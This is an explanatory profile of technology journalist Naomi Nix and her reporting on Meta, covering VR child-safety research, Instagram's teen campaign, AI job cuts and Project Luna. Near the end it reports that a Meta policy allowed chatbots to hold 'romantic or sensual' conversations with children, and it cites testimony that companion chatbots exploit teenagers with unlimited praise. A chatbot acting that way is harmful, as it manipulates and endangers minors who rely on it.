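# Naomi Nix: a technology journalist's reporting on Meta, young users and AI

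## Who is Naomi Nix, and what has she reported about Meta's politics and workforce?

Naomi Nix is an American technology journalist who spent five years covering Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes virtual reality headsets. She began covering the company at Bloomberg News in February 2021, when it was still called Facebook, and continued at The Washington Post from March 2022 until the newspaper laid her off in February 2026. Time magazine hired her as a senior technology correspondent that August. Her articles on Meta cover its role in politics, its employees, its treatment of young users and its AI products.

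### Newark, New York, Washington

Nix covered city politics and schools before she covered technology. She has a bachelor's degree in sociology from Princeton University and a certificate in African-American studies, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. *Washington Post hires Bloomberg reporter Nix* (Ahmed, 2022) lists among her early jobs an internship at the Post, a position as local editor at the community news network Patch.com, and general assignment reporting at the Chicago Tribune Media Group. At The Star-Ledger, New Jersey's largest newspaper, she started on general assignment and then covered City Hall and education in Newark. She led the paper's coverage of the city's 2014 mayoral election, the first after Cory Booker left for the US Senate. Later she was senior education reporter at The 74, an education news site in New York.

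By December 2019 Nix was writing for Bloomberg, where she covered lobbying, technology policy and inequality from the Washington bureau. Social media was a small part of her coverage. *Naomi Nix*, Fortune's page of her republished Bloomberg stories, lists four that she wrote or co-wrote about JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The first, in December 2019, reported Amazon's claim that it had lost the contract to Microsoft because President Trump saw Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, as a political enemy. Bezos also owned The Washington Post, her next employer. In September 2020 Oracle lost its own appeal in the dispute, and two days later the Pentagon reaffirmed its choice of Microsoft. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021.

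In those years she also reported on lawmakers pressing Amazon and eBay to do more about counterfeit goods, and on companies with revenue above $100 million taking relief loans meant for small businesses early in the pandemic. Her Washington coverage included Facebook as well. In May 2020 she contrasted the company's appeasement of Trump with Twitter's open quarrel with him over his posts.

### The Facebook beat at Bloomberg

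In February 2021 Bloomberg assigned her to cover Facebook, Snap and other social media companies. Much of her work was ordinary company news, including Facebook's sales in April 2021, its $299 smart glasses that September, and the 54% jump in the shares of Snapchat's parent in February 2022 after its first profit. In July 2021 she reported that women made up a smaller share of Facebook's workforce than in 2020, an early example of her interest in the company's staff, which continued at the Post.

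The political side of Nix's beat is clearest in *Facebook and Twitter weigh giving a social-media megaphone to the Taliban*, published in August 2021, within a week of the Taliban's capture of Kabul. Nix (2021) described a problem that the companies' rules had not anticipated. Most large platforms already barred the Taliban from holding accounts, but the group was now taking over a state with official accounts. The companies would have to decide whether to hand those over. They also had to decide what to do with other people's posts praising or criticizing the new rulers, since either kind could endanger the person posting.

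Nix compared the positions of three companies, which differed more than one might expect:

- Facebook had the Taliban on its list of dangerous individuals and organizations, because US authorities deem the group terrorist. It allowed the Taliban no accounts and removed posts that explicitly praised or supported them.
- YouTube, which belongs to Google's parent company, also allowed no Taliban accounts. Other people's posts promoting the group could fall foul of its general rules on incitement and hate speech.
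- Twitter cited its policies on glorifying violence, spam and fake accounts, and outlined no specific policy on the Taliban. A purported Taliban spokesman was posting there that same week, promising a "secure environment" for diplomats and charity workers.

Facebook's position was unusual because its ban on the Taliban relied on the U.S. government's judgment of the group. If Washington changed that judgment, Facebook would lose its stated reason for the ban. Nix reported that such a change was at least conceivable. The Biden administration had not decided whether to recognize the new government, and it could offer sanctions relief if the Taliban cut ties with terrorist groups and protected the rights of women and minorities. She expected the companies to take their cues from governments and civil society groups.

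The experts she interviewed disagreed about what the danger was. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, expected the group to use the platforms to advertise a "softer, gentler Taliban". Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice worried instead that Facebook's rule could stifle legitimate argument if users "literally cannot talk about the Taliban except to criticize them". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic & International Studies said the Taliban might restrict Afghans' internet access, probably with Pakistan as a model. The new rulers might also search people's old posts for signs of support for the United States or the fallen government. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council suggested that platforms make it easier for Afghans to delete their accounts and digital traces. Facebook had just begun letting users in Afghanistan stop people outside their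 friends list from sharing or downloading their profile photos.

Brooking also said that the Taliban owed very little to social media, which weakens the story's premise. They had organic support at home long before social media existed, and they used blogs, and Twitter from 2011, mainly to address the outside world. The Islamic State, by contrast, recruited and raised money online. If he was right, a ban would somewhat reduce the Taliban's standing abroad but do little to weaken their control of Afghanistan. The article opens with the prospect of lasting effects on the lives of ordinary Afghans, and the danger from old posts supports that better than the propaganda does.

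The story draws on the companies' stated policies and a range of outside analysts. One of them, Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, noted that such takeovers had happened elsewhere with less American involvement and attention. The story has little from the people who would make the decision. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had told Bloomberg Television only that the company would have to adapt as the risks changed. That is probably as much as anyone could have got that week, but it means the story describes the options without showing how Facebook was choosing among them.

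### Elections and employees at The Washington Post

Nix moved to the Post in March 2022 to cover Meta and other social media companies. She promised on Twitter, in a message Ahmed quoted, to give special attention to "the ways these powerful platforms influence American democracy and global politics".

The first big test of that focus was the congressional elections of November 2022. Before the vote, she reported civil rights groups' complaints about the platforms. In August 2023, a little over a year before the next presidential election, she and her colleague Sarah Ellison reported that Meta and YouTube were retreating from policing political misinformation. The issue had shifted from how companies should apply their rules to a hard case, as in the Taliban story, to how much of this policing they still meant to do.

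Her main account of Meta's workforce, published in May 2023, described a morale crisis inside the company and drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former employees. These interviews are better evidence on morale than the think-tank interviews of 2021, because outside analysts can say little about the mood in an office. But two dozen people are a tiny part of a company that employs tens of thousands, and unhappy employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The interviews can therefore establish that discontent existed and what people said caused it, but not how widespread it was.

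Nix reported repeatedly on Meta's employees. Prowly's *Naomi Nix*, an entry in a database of journalists, lists a later Post story on the company's decision to cut roughly 600 positions in its artificial intelligence division, which it was reorganizing to compete better in AI. Another story followed whistleblowers after they had exposed harms at large technology companies. Many described poor job prospects and isolation in Silicon Valley, but they had no regrets. Some of the disclosures Nix covered concerned children's safety.

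Nix later covered a major legal victory for Meta over the federal government. District Judge James Boasberg ruled that the company was not an illegal monopoly, rejecting the Federal Trade Commission's argument that it had broken antitrust law by acquiring Instagram and WhatsApp. She also reported on Meta's partnership with the Pentagon, which she had covered at Bloomberg. Meta was working with the weapons maker Anduril on a military helmet that uses AI and augmented reality, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. Another subject was the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan. It had backed away from its programs in criminal justice, education and affordable housing, and said it would aim to prevent and cure diseases with the help of AI.

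Two stories from the same period were not about Meta. One covered a report on TikTok posts about the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza, which found 17 pro-Palestinian posts for every pro-Israeli one. Posts on the two sides tended to get the same amount of traction, so the figures point to an imbalance in what people posted and give no sign that TikTok promoted one side more than the other. The other story examined Elon Musk's comparison of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, to the government cuts of the Clinton years. Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, disagreed with the comparison. Clinton had relied on existing government leaders to make targeted cuts, whereas Trump brought in outsiders to make dramatic cuts quickly.

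### Layoff and move to Time

The Post laid off Nix and other staff on February 4, 2026, while she was still covering Meta and other social media companies, as Roush (2026) reported that day in *Tech reporter Nix among the Washington Post layoffs*. Roush (2026) announced her new position on August 19 in *Time hires Nix as senior tech correspondent*.

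## What did her reporting show about Meta and young people?

On September 8, 2025, five months before the Post laid Nix off, she and Jon Swaine published *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say*, an investigation of how Meta handled research on children who used its virtual reality (VR) headsets. Ten senators cited the article under both names in a letter they sent to Mark Zuckerberg the following week (U.S. Senate, 2025).

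### Research on children in virtual reality

Swaine and Nix based the story on the accounts and documents of four people, two of whom still worked at Meta. *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* (Crouse, 2025) describes the other two. Jason Sattizahn had studied VR safety for the company until 2024. The other, who had researched young people and technology there, asked the Post for anonymity because she still worked in the industry. The four had given Congress internal messages, memos and presentations from the past decade. According to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represented them, they were part of a group of six researchers who had also filed their disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

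Former Meta researchers accused the company of using its lawyers to keep evidence of harm to children out of its own research. They said this began in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers. Meta then imposed new rules on research into "sensitive" topics, including children, race and harassment. According to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the company advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal" and not to write that something "violates" a particular law. It also suggested involving lawyers in a project so that attorney-client privilege would protect what researchers wrote to each other.

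The *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) gives the fullest description of how the lawyers worked. Each researcher on a sensitive subject had a legal partner who had to approve their plans, data and reports. The lawyers could rule out a topic, question or method before a study began, and could stop the study while it was running. Afterwards, they could soften the report or remove findings from it. Outside contractors often held the data, which by Sattizahn's account let Meta say it did not know what the data contained.

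The Post's article quoted some of the lawyers, and Senator Richard Blumenthal read the quotations aloud at the hearing that followed, which is transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). In 2023 a lawyer offered to help a researcher reframe a survey of parents that had produced unwelcome answers. She said he could not destroy the answers he already had but could get fewer like them in future. On another occasion a lawyer wanted questions phrased so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". When the researcher said he had not asked adults directly whether their children used the headsets, the lawyer replied, "Okay. That's great."

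These exchanges are probably the best evidence in the story because they do not depend on anyone's memory of a meeting. Meta said the lawyer was helping the researcher keep to the approved purpose of his study, which did not include collecting information about children under 13. That could be true of a single study, but it is harder to accept as a general explanation because the researchers also said that Meta had refused studies meant to collect that information.

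US law gave Meta a reason to be careful about what it learned about its users' ages. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company that knows it has users under 13 must get a parent's consent before collecting their personal data, or remove them. In 2017 a Meta employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the people in some virtual rooms were underage, and warned that this would eventually make headlines. Meta later lowered its minimum age from 13 to 10, in an effort that employees called Project Salsa because they expected it to be "spicy" with regulators.

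### The interview in Germany

The story described an interview at a family's home in Germany, where Meta had recently resumed selling its headsets. A teenage boy told the researchers that strangers in VR had repeatedly made sexual advances to his younger brother, who was under 10. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* repeated the Post's account that, according to Sattizahn, his supervisor then ordered the recording deleted. He later told the senators that the order also covered the team's notes. He said the boys' mother had been horrified and had urged her older son to keep talking even as Meta tried to stop the questions.

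Meta's spokeswoman, Dani Lever, told the Post that the researchers had stitched a few examples together "to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company also answered many of the allegations one by one. Two of the researchers later replied in writing to questions from Senator Marsha Blackburn: Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, and Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. Cayce Savage had led Meta's research on young people in VR. The main points of dispute were these:

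| Allegation | Meta's reply | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor told the team in Germany to delete its evidence. | Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this. Any deletion would have served to comply with US and European privacy law on children under 13. | The team never interviewed the younger boy and did not record his identity. His mother consented. |
| Lawyers rejected studies and edited results. | Lawyers give advice and never edit results. Research leaders choose the studies. | Lawyers did both. They edited nearly every report that Sattizahn published after Haugen's leak. |
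| Meta obstructed research on children's safety. | It had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. | Nobody had alleged a blanket ban. The six had done many of those studies themselves, under the lawyers' restrictions. |
| Meta canceled Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' real ages. | Research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental tools and a check of birth dates. | The parental tools were already public when Meta approved the study, and users can enter a false birth date. |

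The researchers may be reading privacy law too narrowly in the German case. European law protects information about any identifiable person, no matter who supplies it, and a recording of a boy's mother and brother could make him easy to identify. That might justify deleting the recording, but it hardly explains losing the finding, which the team could have written down without names.

The figure of 180 studies is not relevant to any accusation that had been made. Savage added that approving a study is not the same as carrying it out, and gave Project Horton as an example. It had a budget of more than $1 million and the approval of Meta's chief technology officer, but it was cancelled. If her dates are right, the parental tools were not a reason to cancel it, though the birth-date check might have been.

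The researchers and Meta directly contradict each other about the lawyers, and an outsider cannot tell from their statements who is right. The researchers gave their account in sworn declarations, with thousands of pages of documents attached, while Meta gave its account through spokespeople.

Meta was also unclear about its age limit. It told the Post that the headsets were only for people 13 and older and that the packaging made this clear. But the small print on the box, which Savage quoted, allows accounts from age 10 in some regions and gives no minimum age for the headset itself.

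### The Senate hearing

Sattizahn and Savage testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 9, the day after the article appeared. Nix also covered the hearing, according to Prowly's list of her stories. Whistleblower Aid's announcement on the day of publication already gave the hearing's date and title, so the article did not prompt the hearing, and both came from the same disclosure.

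The hearing added figures that need to be read with some caution. In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44 percent of VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. The most common was rudeness, at 39 percent, while physical sexual advances, meaning those made through users' virtual bodies, were at 14 percent. Women reported verbal sexual advances more often than men, at 23 percent compared with 9 percent. Senator Amy Klobuchar cited another result, that 36 percent of users encountered unwanted sexual advances often or every time. Sattizahn, speaking from memory, put sexual harassment at 10 to 20 percent.

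None of these figures is a rate for children. Savage told the senators that she wished she could give one, but that Meta had not allowed the research. When Senator Josh Hawley pressed her for a proportion, she estimated that any child in a VR social space would encounter something very inappropriate. She said she saw such things every time she used the headset.

Some of the senators' summaries went further than the evidence. Savage had testified that most of the people she met in VR sounded younger than 13. Hawley restated this as most of Meta's VR users being under 13, and Savage agreed. But the people one researcher meets in VR are not a representative sample of all users, and many people play alone. Her observation does support the narrower claim that the children were easy to notice, which casts doubt on the idea that Meta was unaware of them.

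Nobody from Meta testified, though several senators invited the company to appear. In their letter of September 16, the ten senators asked Meta to provide, by October 15, its research on harm to young users, its rules for reviewing such studies, and every proposal on minors that had gone through its special review process. At the hearing they had also argued for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a legal duty of care toward young users. The Senate had passed an earlier version 91 to 3, but it had stalled in the House.

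### Instagram's campaign to win back teenagers

The VR researchers said Meta avoided learning how many children used its headsets. On Instagram, Meta was openly trying to attract more teenagers. Nix reported on that campaign in December 2025, using internal documents dated 2023 to 2025.

Instagram aimed to become the world's largest platform for teenagers by 2027, according to YPulse's *Internal documents reveal Instagram is struggling to win back teens* (2025). iPhone in Canada's *Instagram Intensifies Efforts to Win Back Teens* (2025) reported that teenagers' sign-ups and daily use had been falling, particularly in the United States and Europe. In a November 6, 2023 memo, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the business teams to stay "laser focused" on teenagers first and on Threads, Meta's newer social app, second. TelecomLive's *Leaked documents from 2023 reveal Instagram's strategy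 to bring teens back* quoted the memo and noted that dozens of states had sued Meta two weeks earlier, accusing it of hooking adolescents on addictive algorithms.

The documents listed several reasons why teenagers were losing interest in Instagram. They had trouble finding their friends, and 60 percent added nobody on their first day. Trends reached Instagram a week or two after they reached TikTok. Many teenagers still associated the app with pressure to be perfect. Instagram adjusted its algorithms in response and built its marketing around friendship. It also set up "living museums" in its offices, where employees could look at photos of teenagers spending time together and study a typical teenager's day in different countries.

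The timing of the memo probably wasn't as bad as it looks. Mosseri was writing to teams drawing up their plans for 2024, which companies do in November whether or not anyone has sued them. Wanting teenage customers isn't evidence of harming them either, since TikTok and Snapchat want them too.

The campaign is more relevant to what Meta says about its priorities. In January 2024, less than three months after the memo, Zuckerberg testified that Meta does not instruct its teams to focus on engagement, meaning how much people use its products. A campaign to raise teenagers' daily use comes close to contradicting him, though Mosseri's memo names a group of users and no measure of engagement. Sattizahn said that managers in VR had told him to tie even safety work to engagement.

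### What happened to whistleblowers

Nix's story about the careers of technology whistleblowers also appeared in December 2025. Its main example was Yaël Eisenstat, formerly Facebook's head of election integrity. The Signals Network's *Before the year ends* lists the story under Nix's name alone, with the title *She blew the whistle at Meta. Then her career fell apart*.

Eisenstat wrote an op-ed in 2019 alleging that Facebook let political operatives use its ad-targeting tools to mislead voters. She told Nix that her career then stalled for years. HR Grapevine's *Meta & Twitter* (2025) reported Meta's position that the policies she criticized were designed to avoid censoring political speech, which responds to the op-ed but doesn't address what happened to her afterwards.

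It is hard to tell from such accounts how much the whistleblowing was to blame. Employers seldom explain why they did not hire someone, and a reporter looking for whistleblowers with damaged careers will find some. Savage is a partial counterexample, because she was lead user researcher for eBay's live shopping service when she testified. Sattizahn's case is more worrying. Senator Chuck Grassley told the hearing that Sattizahn received a review of "exceeds expectation" in March 2023, warned his managers that October that Meta was breaking COPPA, and lost his job six months later. The order of events suggests retaliation but does not prove it. In 2026, Grassley cited Swaine and Nix's article in a letter to Meta about alleged retaliation against whistleblowers and asked for answers by August 5.

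### Parental controls and Teen Accounts

Meta usually responds to worries about young users by saying that it gives parents tools to supervise them. In early 2024, Nix reported that few families used these tools. When Instagram introduced Teen Accounts that September, with stricter default settings for users under 18, she posted doubts about them. The doubts were her own assessment, but her earlier reporting largely explains them, since a safeguard that depends on parents does little if most parents never use it.

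Documents from the VR disclosure later supported her on the first point. In one survey, only 2 percent of parents had turned on Instagram's controls, according to the senators' letter. Sattizahn recalled rates of 2 to 10 percent in VR. Savage's research suggested that rates were low partly because parents helped set up the headset and then left the child to use it, and many did not know that their children were talking to strangers.

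Teen Accounts avoid part of this problem because the stricter settings apply automatically, without a parent having to find them. Low use of the older tools is therefore weaker evidence against Teen Accounts than it may seem. But both researchers stressed that the defaults protect only teenagers whose age Meta knows. According to an internal Meta document, 57.5 percent of teenagers on its Quest headsets lied about their age. The figure for Instagram may be quite different, but a teenager who has claimed to be an adult there will not get a Teen Account by default.

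States were also suing Meta over similar questions. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in December 2023, saying that it had failed to protect young users from child sexual abuse material and had let adults solicit explicit images from them. According to Fortune (2024), passages of the complaint that became public in January 2024 cited employees' messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021 about the ability of adult strangers to contact children. Torrez filed the suit 21 months before Swaine and Nix published their investigation, so it was not based on their reporting in that story.

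## What has she reported on AI chatbots, alone and with colleagues?

Nix has written about Meta's AI mostly as a business, covering the products the company planned, the researchers it hired and laid off, and the computing power it bought. None of her known articles is about AI chatbots and child safety. Other Post reporters covered that subject, and Reuters published the leading investigation of Meta's own chatbots.

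### How AI entered the Meta beat

AI became part of the Meta beat when the company added a chatbot to its apps. In September 2023 Zuckerberg presented Meta AI, an assistant for Meta's messaging apps, along with more than a dozen characters based on celebrities such as Tom Brady and Paris Hilton. Fortune (2023) described him playing a fantasy role-playing game on stage with a virtual Snoop Dogg. The assistant ran on Llama 2, Meta's language model, and worked with Microsoft's Bing search engine. Meta also connected it to its smart glasses, so wearers could ask questions aloud, such as how long to cook chicken.

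In 2025 Meta released a separate app to compete with ChatGPT. OODA Loop's *Meta launches stand-alone AI app to take on ChatGPT* mentions a Discover feed where users could see how others were using the assistant, which made the app somewhat like a social network.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Meta AI was open to users as young as 13 and appeared beside their real friends in their direct messages. Some versions acted as companion chatbots, with names like "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach", and many parents didn't realize their children could talk to them. Although Nix covered Meta's treatment of young users, most of her AI stories were about other subjects.

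### Research labs and job cuts

In March 2024 Nix, Cat Zakrzewski and Gerrit De Vynck reported that the cost of working with AI models was shutting university researchers out of the field. Their story, which ITPro Today republished, begins with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had asked President Biden to fund a national warehouse of computing power and data. Li had just attended the State of the Union address as the guest of Anna Eshoo, a congresswoman whose bill would fund such a warehouse.

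The most striking comparison in the story is between Meta, which aimed to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips that AI models need, and Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group, which had 68. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets a whole company's purchasing target against one research group's equipment, and Meta needs chips to run its products as well as for research. The figures on output and hiring are more persuasive. In 2022 the technology industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and academics produced three, whereas in 2014 most breakthroughs came from universities. Nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. Meta's median pay package for an AI research scientist rose from $256,000 in 2020 to $335,250 in 2023.

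The story does include one model that a rich university could probably afford to develop if it cared about the project. Stanford researchers estimated that Google DeepMind's Chinchilla had cost $2.1 million to develop. Neil Thompson, who studies progress in computing at MIT, was more worried about the trend. He said each improvement would take more money, computers and data, and people without them would have to stop participating.

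The reporters also looked at how dependence on companies affects research. Nearly 40 percent of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author who worked for a technology company, and industry grants often paid for doctoral students. David Harris, a former research manager on Meta's responsible AI team, said that corporate labs may not censor results but may influence which projects researchers take on. Eighteen months later, the VR researchers accused Meta of censoring its own staff's results and influencing which projects they took on.

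Google's spokesperson replied that companies and universities should develop the science together, and that Google still routinely published its research. Microsoft had donated $20 million in computing credits to the national project. The story has no reply from a Meta spokesperson, but it notes that Zuckerberg had told investors he wanted FAIR, the company's AI research lab, to work "closer together" with the team that built generative AI products, while FAIR kept a longer time horizon. Unnamed people familiar with such labs told the reporters that scientists there had traditionally chosen their own projects and that the companies had judged them by their publications.

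In October 2025, Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from an AI organization of several thousand people. Nix reported in *Meta cuts 600 workers in AI unit as it races to compete* that the cuts would affect FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spare TBD Lab, a new group that was still expected to hire. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told employees in a memo that a smaller team would make decisions more quickly.

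Axios reported the news first, as Nix acknowledged, and a Meta spokesman confirmed it. Nix added the background. Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Wang's start-up, Scale AI, and had recruited researchers from OpenAI, Apple and Google at enormous salaries. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, had announced her departure in April, after years in which Meta tried to bring the once-independent lab into line with its business. The 2024 story had described an earlier stage of this change. Wang's stated reason, faster decisions, may well be true, but it doesn't explain why Meta cut its research lab and protected a group it had just set up.

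### Project Luna

In November 2025 Nix reported that Meta was developing a personalized daily briefing for Facebook users, known internally as Project Luna. Records the Post reviewed showed that Meta's AI would analyze Facebook content and "external sources" and push custom updates to each user. An anonymous source with knowledge of the project said Meta would first try the briefing on a small number of users in a few cities, including New York and San Francisco. Slashdot's *Meta Plans New AI-Powered 'Morning Brief' Drawn From Facebook and 'External Sources'* quotes the story at some length.

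The records are good evidence of what Meta wanted the briefing to do, but the only source for the test cities is one unnamed person. The story also describes Meta as already "testing" the product and later as planning to test it. The later description is more specific, so the public trial had probably not begun.

Tech Edition's *Meta explores an AI briefing tool aimed at Facebook users* (2025) noted that Luna resembled ChatGPT Pulse, an OpenAI feature that already gave people personalized updates from various online sources. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, both send information without waiting for a question. The article also pointed to older products of the same kind, including Samsung's Now Brief, which collects news, travel details and reminders on a phone. Meta had an obvious reason to want a similar product, because it was spending heavily on AI but its consumer AI products had gained little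 traction.

Tech Edition expected Luna to rely mainly on Facebook activity. That would have given Meta material that OpenAI lacked, such as posts from a user's friends. But the records also mentioned external sources, which were likely to cause more trouble. According to the Post's story, Meta had at times featured mainstream news prominently on Facebook and at other times removed news links altogether, as regulators pressed it to pay publishers. More recently, publishers had sued it, alleging that it infringed their copyright when training its AI models. A briefing that summarized their articles could give readers less reason to visit their sites.

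When the story ran, Meta had not confirmed whether it would test Luna more widely or release it. About two weeks later, on December 5, it announced that Meta AI would answer questions about the news with material from partners including CNN, Fox News, Le Monde and USA Today. The answers would link to the partners' websites, according to SpaceDaily's *Meta partners with news outlets to expand AI content* (2025). This arrangement dealt with part of the problem with publishers. It was close to the plan for Luna, except that users still had to ask Meta AI for the news.

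Meta added several features to Meta AI in July 2026, including morning briefings. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is upgrading its AI assistant to automate recurring tasks* that the briefings drew on a user's calendar and that Meta was releasing them in a limited number of markets through the Meta AI app and website, with WhatsApp to follow. Meta (2026) described the features as a move from answering questions to planning and carrying out tasks, using a new model called Muse Spark 1.1.

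These briefings may have grown out of Luna, or another team at Meta may have had a similar idea. Tolomia doesn't mention Luna, and a calendar summary in a separate app is quite different from a digest of Facebook posts and outside news. Nix's story was right that Meta wanted its AI to brief people every morning, but it is unclear whether the product in the records was ever released to the public.

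### Smart glasses

Nix had covered Meta's glasses since 2021, when she and Mark Gurman wrote Bloomberg's story on the $299 pair. In a later Post story about Zuckerberg's bet on the metaverse (his name for a shared virtual world), she reported that virtual and augmented reality devices were still struggling to become popular after he had promoted them for more than a decade.

In February 2026, after the Post laid her off, she commented on Meta's plan to put facial recognition into its smart glasses. Like her earlier post about Teen Accounts, this was comment rather than reporting. The plan raises a different problem from a chatbot in the glasses. A person who asks Meta AI about chicken has chosen to use it, but facial recognition would also affect passers-by who haven't chosen to take part.

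### Who she wrote with

Nix has shared bylines throughout her time on the beat. The confirmed examples include these:

| Date | Outlet | Subject | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Bloomberg | Facebook's smart glasses | Mark Gurman |
| February 2022 | Bloomberg | The first profit at Snapchat's parent | Kurt Wagner |
| August 2023 | The Washington Post | Meta and YouTube's retreat from policing misinformation | Sarah Ellison |
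| March 2024 | The Washington Post | The cost of AI research for universities | Cat Zakrzewski, Gerrit De Vynck |
| 2024 | The Washington Post | Diversity groups in technology | Cat Zakrzewski, Nitasha Tiku |
| September 2025 | The Washington Post | Meta's research on children in VR | Jon Swaine |

At Bloomberg she shared bylines even on routine company news. The examples of shared bylines at the Post are all either stories that went beyond a single company or, in the case of the VR research, a long investigation. She wrote the story about the AI job cuts alone. Prowly lists the Luna story among her articles but leaves out co-authors, so it's unclear from that list whether she wrote it alone.

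The credits do not show who did what. For the story on university research, ITPro Today prints only the three reporters' names. They may have divided the work roughly by subject, with Zakrzewski, who covered technology policy, reporting the passages about Congress, De Vynck those about Google and Nix those about Meta. But reporters on a joint story often make calls for each other's sections.

### The Post's chatbot stories by other reporters

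Tiku, not Nix, wrote the Post's reporting on Character.AI, a company that lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Their shared byline makes it easy to credit Nix by mistake. In December 2024 Tiku published *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide*. According to a Reuters story republished by RNZ (2025), a Florida mother has sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which she blames on a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character.

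Tiku's article reached the Senate much as Nix's work did. Torney (2025) cited it in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 16, 2025, the date of the senators' letter to Zuckerberg. He argued that companion chatbots exploit teenagers' need for validation by offering unlimited praise without the healthy challenges of a real relationship.

Two more Post reporters wrote about children and chatbots. Heather Kelly covered teenagers' sexual conversations with AI, and Caitlin Gibson told the story of an 11-year-old girl through her chat logs. Nix wrote neither article. Prowly lists eleven of her Post articles, and none is about chatbots and minors. The list is incomplete and predates her move to Time, so it can't rule out such an article, but the lack of one is consistent with the rest of her known work.

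Jeff Horwitz's investigation for Reuters is the leading one on Meta's chatbots and children, and is part of a body of work that won a Pulitzer Prize. On August 14, 2025, he revealed that an internal Meta policy had allowed its chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations (Hendrix, 2025, *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*).

Swaine and Nix published their VR investigation less than four weeks later, and Georgetown Law cites the two findings one after the other. Both concern sexual approaches to children on Meta's products. In VR, the approaches came from other headset users, and Meta was accused of avoiding learning about them. The chatbots were Meta's own, and the policy described what the company had decided to let them write.
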